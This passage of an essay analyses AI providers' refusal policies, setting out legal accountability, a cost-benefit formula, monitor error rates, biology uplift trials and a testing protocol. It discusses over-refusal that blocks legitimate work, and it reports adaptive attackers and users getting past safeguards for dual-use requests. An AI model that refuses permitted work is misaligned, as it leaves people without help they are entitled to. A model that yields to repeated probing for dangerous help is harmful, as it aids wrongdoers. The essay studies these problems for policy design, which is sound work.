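In a real case resembling the bus question, the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting asked ChatGPT beforehand how the country would react to a shooting there and when the student union was busiest. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, writes that a person who gave ChatGPT's answers would be an accomplice to murder. But she concludes from *Lauria* that neither the model nor its developers could be accomplices, because the model has no desires and the developers have no stake in the crime.

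Her reading of *Lauria* is probably too generous to suppliers, since the court left open whether knowledge alone might be enough for a crime as serious as murder. The larger difficulty is finding a person who knew. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) considers it nearly impossible to prove a developer's guilty mind at the scale of modern systems, because the model can deal with each user without any employee being involved. Sheppard suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind, where a chatbot has full information about a highly foreseeable crime and still produces an answer that clearly helps. She admits that this leaves open whom to punish and how. Her proposal avoids that problem if it is used as a rule for refusing, because a provider can train a model to stop helping in that situation without deciding whether software can be guilty.

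Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two American prosecutions to predict how courts might treat AI companies. Staff at Backpage, a site that carried ads for prostitution, edited the ads and coached customers on how to word them. Juries convicted several of its officers. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. The article draws three considerations from the contrast: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company built its business around them.

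A general-purpose model fits this comparison awkwardly. Its developer offers the same service to everyone, as FedEx did, but the model's answers can be as detailed and personal as the coaching at Backpage. According to Just Security, companies face little risk of conviction unless they deliberately help criminals, though one that ignored repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm could be at risk.

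Florida's attorney general takes a harder line. His office relies on a state rule that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as responsible as the person who commits it, according to TechRadar's *I won't provide instructions, tactics, or advice*. TechRadar objects that a chatbot is neither a counsellor nor a conspirator. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* argues that regulation should instead concern the real people who decide what a chatbot can say. That view is more useful, but it still requires proof of what those people knew. The attorney general evidently wants more than existing law provides, since WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that he is seeking a new law that would include criminal penalties.

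In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, all now old, for complicity. They used Chinese and American court judgments to write 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence. One of the models, GPT-4o, avoided giving unlawful help only about 57 per cent of the time. The models helped less with violent and severe crimes than with common, less extreme ones such as illegal gambling.

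Wang and colleagues consider this a weakness, but the *Lauria* court deliberately drew a similar line. Wang and colleagues also define complicity more broadly than a court does. Some of the requests ask for help excusing a crime after the event, which is different from helping someone commit it.

Religious writers have mostly considered how believers should build or use AI. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019), which the Conservative Jewish movement's law committee approved unanimously, sets out principles that should govern such machines. Catholic Moral Theology's *Are Chatbots Like War?* proposes judging the use of AI by the criteria for a just war. *Blocking Excuses in Dealing with Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Al-Ahidab, 2026) applies blocking the means directly to AI. Shamsuddin mentions that a Malaysian mufti used the same principle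 in 2020 to forbid FaceApp, an app that alters photographs of faces, partly because people might use it to imitate the other sex. The mufti could only allow or forbid the whole app, but an AI provider can refuse one kind of request and answer the rest, so it has less excuse for a broad ban.

### Refusing, punishing and selling

None of the four users has clearly attempted a crime, but refusing the man who asks about the bus is easy to defend. A refusal requires much less proof than a conviction because it is not a punishment. Ordering Geddes out of the school would likewise have required much less proof than convicting him.

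Providers can also suspend users or report them to the police. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) judges the moderation of Twitter, Pinterest and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 by standards of procedural justice, and describes account suspension as banishment. That is a strong word for losing access to an image generator, but it is fair when someone's work and records are all in the account. A provider should therefore want better evidence to suspend a user than to decline a request, and better still to report anyone to the police. If it suspended everyone who asked for the template, the script and the list, it would suspend 49 honest people for each fraudster.

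Even a plain refusal becomes more serious when a few companies supply all the best models. A customer turned away by one grocer can go to another, but if every leading provider refuses the virology question, the effect on the virologist is close to a ban. *Blind Refusal* suggests that switching often doesn't help, since models from seven families declined 75 per cent of requests for help getting around rules that people had good reason to break, such as unjust ones. Refusals can also restrict careful people more than criminals. Some of the criminals Talos studied switched to less restricted models, but a hospital researcher may not be free to do that because her employer decides which software she can use.

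A state that banned the same help would usually have to publish the rule and defend it in court. In California, *Sokol* gave even a telephone customer under suspicion a prompt chance to object. A user whose request is refused often has nobody to appeal to, and a company that refuses all requests on a topic should at least give people an explanation and a way to contest mistakes. It does not need to offer a hearing to the man who threatened his brother-in-law, since he supplied the evidence himself and can get the bus times anyway.

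The comparison with selling also has limits. Rav Ashi told sellers to assume an innocent motive where they could, which is sensible for a farmer with one cow to sell. A model gives roughly the same answer to everyone who sends the same message, so deciding how it should respond is closer to making a law than to making a sale. If ten million people ask a question and one in a million means harm, a policy of assuming innocence will help about ten wrongdoers, and the provider can know this beforehand without knowing who they are. A policy of refusing will just as predictably turn away the millions who mean no harm.

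Rules for lawmakers therefore fit a refusal policy better than some of the rules for shopkeepers. For example, Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research would have broken Maimonides' rule that a court must tell people when a rule is a precaution. Lawmakers should also treat like cases alike, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested did not. In both the Chinese and American tests, people who said they had lower-prestige jobs were more likely to get unlawful help. So were elderly people in the Chinese tests and people who were not white in the American ones. Following such advice could get them into legal trouble.

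### Innocent people as suspects

Al-Shafi'i's followers would object that the virologist has done nothing wrong and that the fear of what might follow is, in Carr's account, conjecture. The objection is right about any refusal that implies she is dangerous. It is weaker against a rule that applies to everyone who asks, just as scanning every bag at an airport doesn't accuse any passenger of carrying a bomb. But such a rule still denies her help with her experiment, and that probably matters more to most researchers than the insult.

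Providers reply that they can often do something milder than refuse. Partial help or a fallback to a weaker model may be nearly as good a substitute as *undhurna* was for *ra'ina* for a student with a school biology question, but not for a virologist whose problem only the stronger model can solve. Ibn Ashur, a 20th-century Tunisian jurist whom Shamsuddin cites, would consider how much the community needs a means and whether it could reach the same end in another way. Society badly needs virology, and the weaker model serves specialists poorly, so by his criterion it is better to verify them than to leave them permanently with that model.

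Verification still requires innocent people to prove their innocence, but only once rather than at every question. This helps a researcher at a university, but not one whom the scheme won't admit. She still bears the full burden of the restriction, which only the seriousness of a possible epidemic can justify.

The same milder measures are hard to justify for the list of retirement homes. A provider that would never refuse the list might still require identification from the new account because the check seems minor. But the daughter looking for a home for her father would then have to hand over her passport details, while the fraudster could use a public directory instead.

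## How to evaluate a policy of refusing precursor requests

Asking for identification before supplying a public list of retirement homes burdens every honest newcomer and hardly hinders a fraudster. A provider can compare these two effects for any refusal with a short calculation. Let $p$ be the chance that the person making a request means harm, $u$ the uplift from an answer, $H$ the harm if the plan succeeds, and $b$ the loss to an innocent person whom the provider refuses. On average, a refusal prevents harm worth $p \times u \times H$ and costs innocent people $(1-p) \times b$. Refusing is therefore worth its cost when

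$$p\,u\,H > (1-p)\,b$$

Here $u$ is a difference between two probabilities. If an answer raises a wrongdoer's chance of success from 5 to 15 per cent, $u$ is 0.1. Suppose that one requester in 100,000 means harm. Then refusing pays only if

$$\frac{H}{b} > \frac{1-p}{p\,u} = \frac{0.99999}{0.00001 \times 0.1} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

If a refusal wastes $5 worth of an innocent person's time, the harm must exceed $5 million to justify refusing. One family's stolen savings would fall far short of that, while an epidemic would easily exceed it.

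Falling back to a weaker model lowers $b$, because the innocent user still gets some help. If the weaker model does four-fifths of the job, the user's loss falls to a fifth, and the harm needs to be only 200,000 times the loss from a full refusal. But the weaker model may also help the wrongdoer, so $u$ should count only the extra help the stronger one would have given him. If the weaker model gives him half the uplift, the figure rises to 400,000.

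Availability elsewhere lowers $u$. If a public directory is available, the fraudster may need the model so little that $u$ is 0.0001, and the harm would then have to be a billion times $b$ to justify refusal. The directory also lowers $b$, because the daughter looking for a home for her father can use it too, so a provider has to count availability on both sides. The two often fall by different amounts, for example when a criminal can switch models and a hospital researcher can't.

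Earlier requests in a conversation change $p$. Suppose, as before, that one in 50 people who ask for the bank-style template, the mailing script and the list is a fraudster. Suppose also that he would steal $50,000 if he succeeded, that the list raises his chance of success by 0.001, and that a refusal costs an honest user $5. Refusing the list then prevents an average loss of $1.00 per request but costs an average of $4.90, so the provider should supply it.

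### Ten harmful requests in a million

A monitor lets the provider refuse only requests that look suspicious. If ten in a million requests are harmful, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag about 10,000 harmless requests along with nine or ten harmful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests | 9.5 | 0.5 |
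| 999,990 innocent requests | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

The provider blocks about 10,000 innocent requests to stop nine or ten harmful ones, so only about one blocked request in 1,050 comes from a wrongdoer.

These false blocks may still be worth it. With $u$ at 0.1, refusing the flagged requests is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 10,500 times $b$, compared with a million times for refusing everybody. If the provider already has the monitor, refusing everybody would stop an average of only 0.5 more harmful requests and block another 990,000 innocent ones. Going that far is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 20 million times $b$.

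We can use the same arithmetic to decide how to improve a monitor. Halving the share of innocent requests it flags would lower the required harm from 10,500 to about 5,300 times $b$, while catching every harmful request would lower it only to 10,000 times $b$.

### Estimating who means harm

$p$ is the hardest of the four quantities to measure. If ten requests in a million are harmful, investigators who read a random sample of 100,000 would expect to find one. In practice, they look where they already suspect something, which finds cases but doesn't show how many they missed.

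Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, from espionage to scams, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases, so nobody can calculate $p$ from them, but they do show that the parts of a harmful project can look ordinary. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. He asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, requests that Anthropic says "seem individually mundane".

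Even a full investigation may not establish what someone intended. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the names of the scientists it had blocked partly because it was unsure of their aims. One had asked for help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company erred on the side of caution in all five of its biology cases because of the possible consequences. That may have been sensible, but the number of banned accounts can't be taken as the number of wrongdoers. A provider should use a range for $p$ and have a second team classify the same cases without knowing the first team's verdicts.

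### What human trials show about uplift

Researchers have learned more about $u$, mostly in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

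Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

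So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit, but its results limit how large that benefit could have been. The upper limit for completing all three central tasks was a 2.62-fold improvement, which would raise a success rate of 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. At that limit, $u$ would be about 0.11 for this part of the work, and a weapon maker would still have other steps to complete.

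The trial found a smaller effect than test scores had suggested. According to one researcher's reflections on the trial, published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Many people took the trial to mean that novices lacked practical skill that no written answer could supply.

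That explanation is now less convincing. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, people had to choose DNA fragments and assemble them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and method, so the success rate at the practical step was as high as 41 per cent rather than 21. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

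The effect was already large for work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, so the safeguards of 2025 were not reducing $u$ by much.

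A company can run such a trial before it releases a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Amazon with 527 participants, most of whom had a little relevant education. The participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a search engine and some with an unreleased model. One group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

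Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the threshold. In the chemical part, experts judged that 69 per cent of the model-assisted work included expert-level instruction, yet the plans were not materially better than plans written with a search engine. So a provider that treats alarming text as proof of uplift will refuse too much. But nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are only expert opinion about what would have happened.

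Uplift also depends on who is asking. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. The $u$ in the rule should therefore be an average over the people likely to misuse the answer, but most trials have tested people who may not resemble them. Uplift can also be negative if a model's answers mislead the user. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word assumes an improvement.

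Two design changes would make these trials more useful for deciding what to refuse. First, the control groups had no AI, but a wrongdoer refused by one company can still use a downloaded model, so the control group should have the best such model. Brown and colleagues similarly measure uplift against a weak model without safeguards. Second, the trials compare full access to a model with none, but a refusal policy withholds only some answers, so a third group should use the model with the policy in force. The difference between that group and the one with unrestricted access is the uplift that the policy removes.

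### What a refusal costs the user

User studies measure part of $b$. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Partial help, meaning general information without details someone could act on, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The users' actual motives barely affected how they felt. The nine leading models in the study rarely gave partial help unprompted, and six reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued it. Training a model on such scores may teach it to refuse in the way users dislike most.

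Explanations help too. People in a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than replies that gave information or suggested something else, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper that classifies refusals.

These studies measure how people feel about a reply, which is easier than measuring what they lose. A virologist may appreciate a courteous partial answer and still be unable to finish her experiment. To measure that loss, a provider could give volunteer virologists realistic tasks and randomly assign each of them a full answer, partial help, a fallback or a refusal. It could then record how long they take, how good their results are and how many give up. The tasks should be harmless, so that volunteers who get full answers learn nothing dangerous.

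A provider should also count losses beyond the refused request. If a clinician gives up on a useful analysis, her patients lose its benefits too. Secret restrictions also make users doubt unrestricted answers. Fortune (2026) reports that before the dispute over Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, developers had already complained about quiet changes to Anthropic's coding tool that they said made it worse. Such doubts are hard to measure, but an evaluation that leaves them out treats them as harmless.

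### A test protocol

Before testing a policy, the provider should write down which harm the policy is meant to prevent and what results would lead the provider to drop it. Otherwise almost any result can seem to support the policy. If it stops few wrongdoers, the provider can call for a stricter one, and if it blocks many people, the provider can say this shows how seriously it takes safety.

The first thing to test is how the policy treats matched benign requests. The provider should collect these from people who do the work, such as nurses, teachers and choir secretaries, and report the results separately from those for ordinary traffic. Sun and colleagues give a formula for combining the two. If $m$ is the share of benign requests that match a piece of a harmful task, and the policy blocks a share $d$ of those and $g$ of the others, its overall false-block rate is

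$$m\,d + (1-m)\,g$$

Suppose 2 per cent of benign requests resemble precursors to harm, and the policy blocks 40 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. The policy would then block about 0.9 per cent of all benign requests. A company could truthfully advertise that it wrongly blocks less than 1 per cent of benign requests, even though it blocks 40 per cent of those from the people whose work most resembles the harm.

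Testers should evaluate a policy on whole tasks as well as single requests, because refusing one necessary step may be enough to stop a harmful task or ruin a legitimate one. For each policy, they should report the share of harmful tasks that still succeed and the share of legitimate tasks that people finish. For the most dangerous subjects, they can substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills.

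An evaluation of a refusal policy should allow repeated attempts. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a simulated attacker that always approached the tasks in the same way succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time, while one that learned from which requests got through succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time. A single-attempt test can therefore make a policy look much stronger than it is. Repeated use matters for honest users too, because even a low false-block rate adds up over many requests.

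Testers should next find out what refused users do instead. They can give refused users a search engine and the best downloadable model, then measure how many finish the task and how much longer they take. Two cases reported by Anthropic support running this test. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile-guidance software had already built simulation tools that worked without it, and may have been able to keep using them after Anthropic banned its accounts. A researcher in China who was building electronic warfare software ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude. The policy burdens the wrong people if wrongdoers can finish with substitutes and honest users can't.

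The provider should then break down false blocks by profession and language, because an average across all users would hide a policy that rarely blocks programmers but often blocks toxicologists. Native speakers should write or check the requests used to compare languages, since a poor machine translation might look suspicious for reasons unrelated to its subject. Small groups need larger samples than the provider might expect. If testers send 100 requests from midwives and the policy blocks none, the actual rate of false blocks could still be about 3 per cent. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need about 300 requests with no blocks.

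Appeals give real users a remedy and the provider more evidence. The provider should report how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often reviewers reverse the decision. It can't treat the share reversed as the false-block rate, because most refused users never appeal and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Experts should also review a random sample of blocks that nobody contested. If all 10,000 people wrongly blocked in the earlier example appealed and each case took five minutes, the reviewers would need more than 800 hours. A provider that doesn't have enough reviewers to correct its wrongful blocks should change its policy to make fewer of them.

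Finally, every policy needs a review date. The 2025 laboratory trial is already out of date because models have improved, which raises $u$. But downloadable models have improved too, which lowers the $u$ of any one company's answers. A policy can therefore become too weak or too strict without anyone editing it. Anthropic says it adjusts its safeguards to each model's abilities, and that it used lighter ones on its 2025 models because its tests put them well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. A company could review its policy at every major release and at least every six months, and let a restriction lapse unless somebody renews it with current evidence. For the gravest harms, it may prefer to keep the restriction during the review, but it should still have to publish the result.

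### Guesses and individual claims

Writing down estimates of $H$ and $p$ lets other people challenge them. Critics can fairly object that both are guesses and that a formula only makes them look scientific, but a provider that answers or refuses has already made some judgement about both. Often the provider doesn't need precise figures. In the bank fraud example, refusing the list is worthwhile only if more than one in eleven people who ask for all three items is a fraudster, so the provider should supply it whether the true share is one in 50 or one in 5,000.

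That reply works less well for an epidemic. Suppose the harm is a trillion dollars, $u$ is 0.001 and a refusal costs a researcher $500. Refusing is worthwhile if more than one requester in two million intends harm, and no provider can tell whether the true share is ten times higher or lower than that. With a harm that large, even a tiny, made-up value of $u$ can justify refusing almost any question about biology.

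The provider should therefore refuse only when it has evidence of uplift, and should count improbable benefits as carefully as improbable harms. If one refused question in ten million would have led to a medicine worth $10 billion, that adds $1,000 to the average loss from a refusal. The break-even share of wrongdoers then rises from one in two million to about one in 670,000.

Independent forecasts can also narrow the range of guesses. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift, if a repeat of the laboratory trial found one, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They therefore didn't assume that risk rises in proportion to laboratory skill. After they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together.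 The estimates could still be wrong, but a provider that relies on outside estimates is less able to choose whichever number suits it.

A different objection is that adding up gains and losses ignores what each person can reasonably demand. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and suffering electric shocks. The station can't free him without interrupting its World Cup broadcast. Most people think it should free him at once, however many viewers are watching. Applied to refusals, this view implies that a great many small annoyances shouldn't outweigh one person's life, even if they add up to a larger loss. It therefore sometimes favours refusing when the formula doesn't.

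However, the technician is certainly suffering, whereas a refusal usually spares people nobody can identify only a very small risk. People accept small risks to strangers for modest conveniences, as when they drive to a concert, so the comparison is much weaker for a request that almost never leads to harm.

The objection also applies in the other direction. When the average loss is $5, thousands of people may each lose a minute while one scientist loses a year's work. She can reasonably object that other people's small gains in safety don't justify so large a loss to her. The formula can't account for this, because it treats her loss the same as an equal loss spread over thousands of people. A provider should therefore record the largest losses as well as the average, and limit how much any one person can lose. If a policy makes a model useless for one profession, the provider should give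 people in that profession a practical way to get verified access, even when the total already favours refusal.
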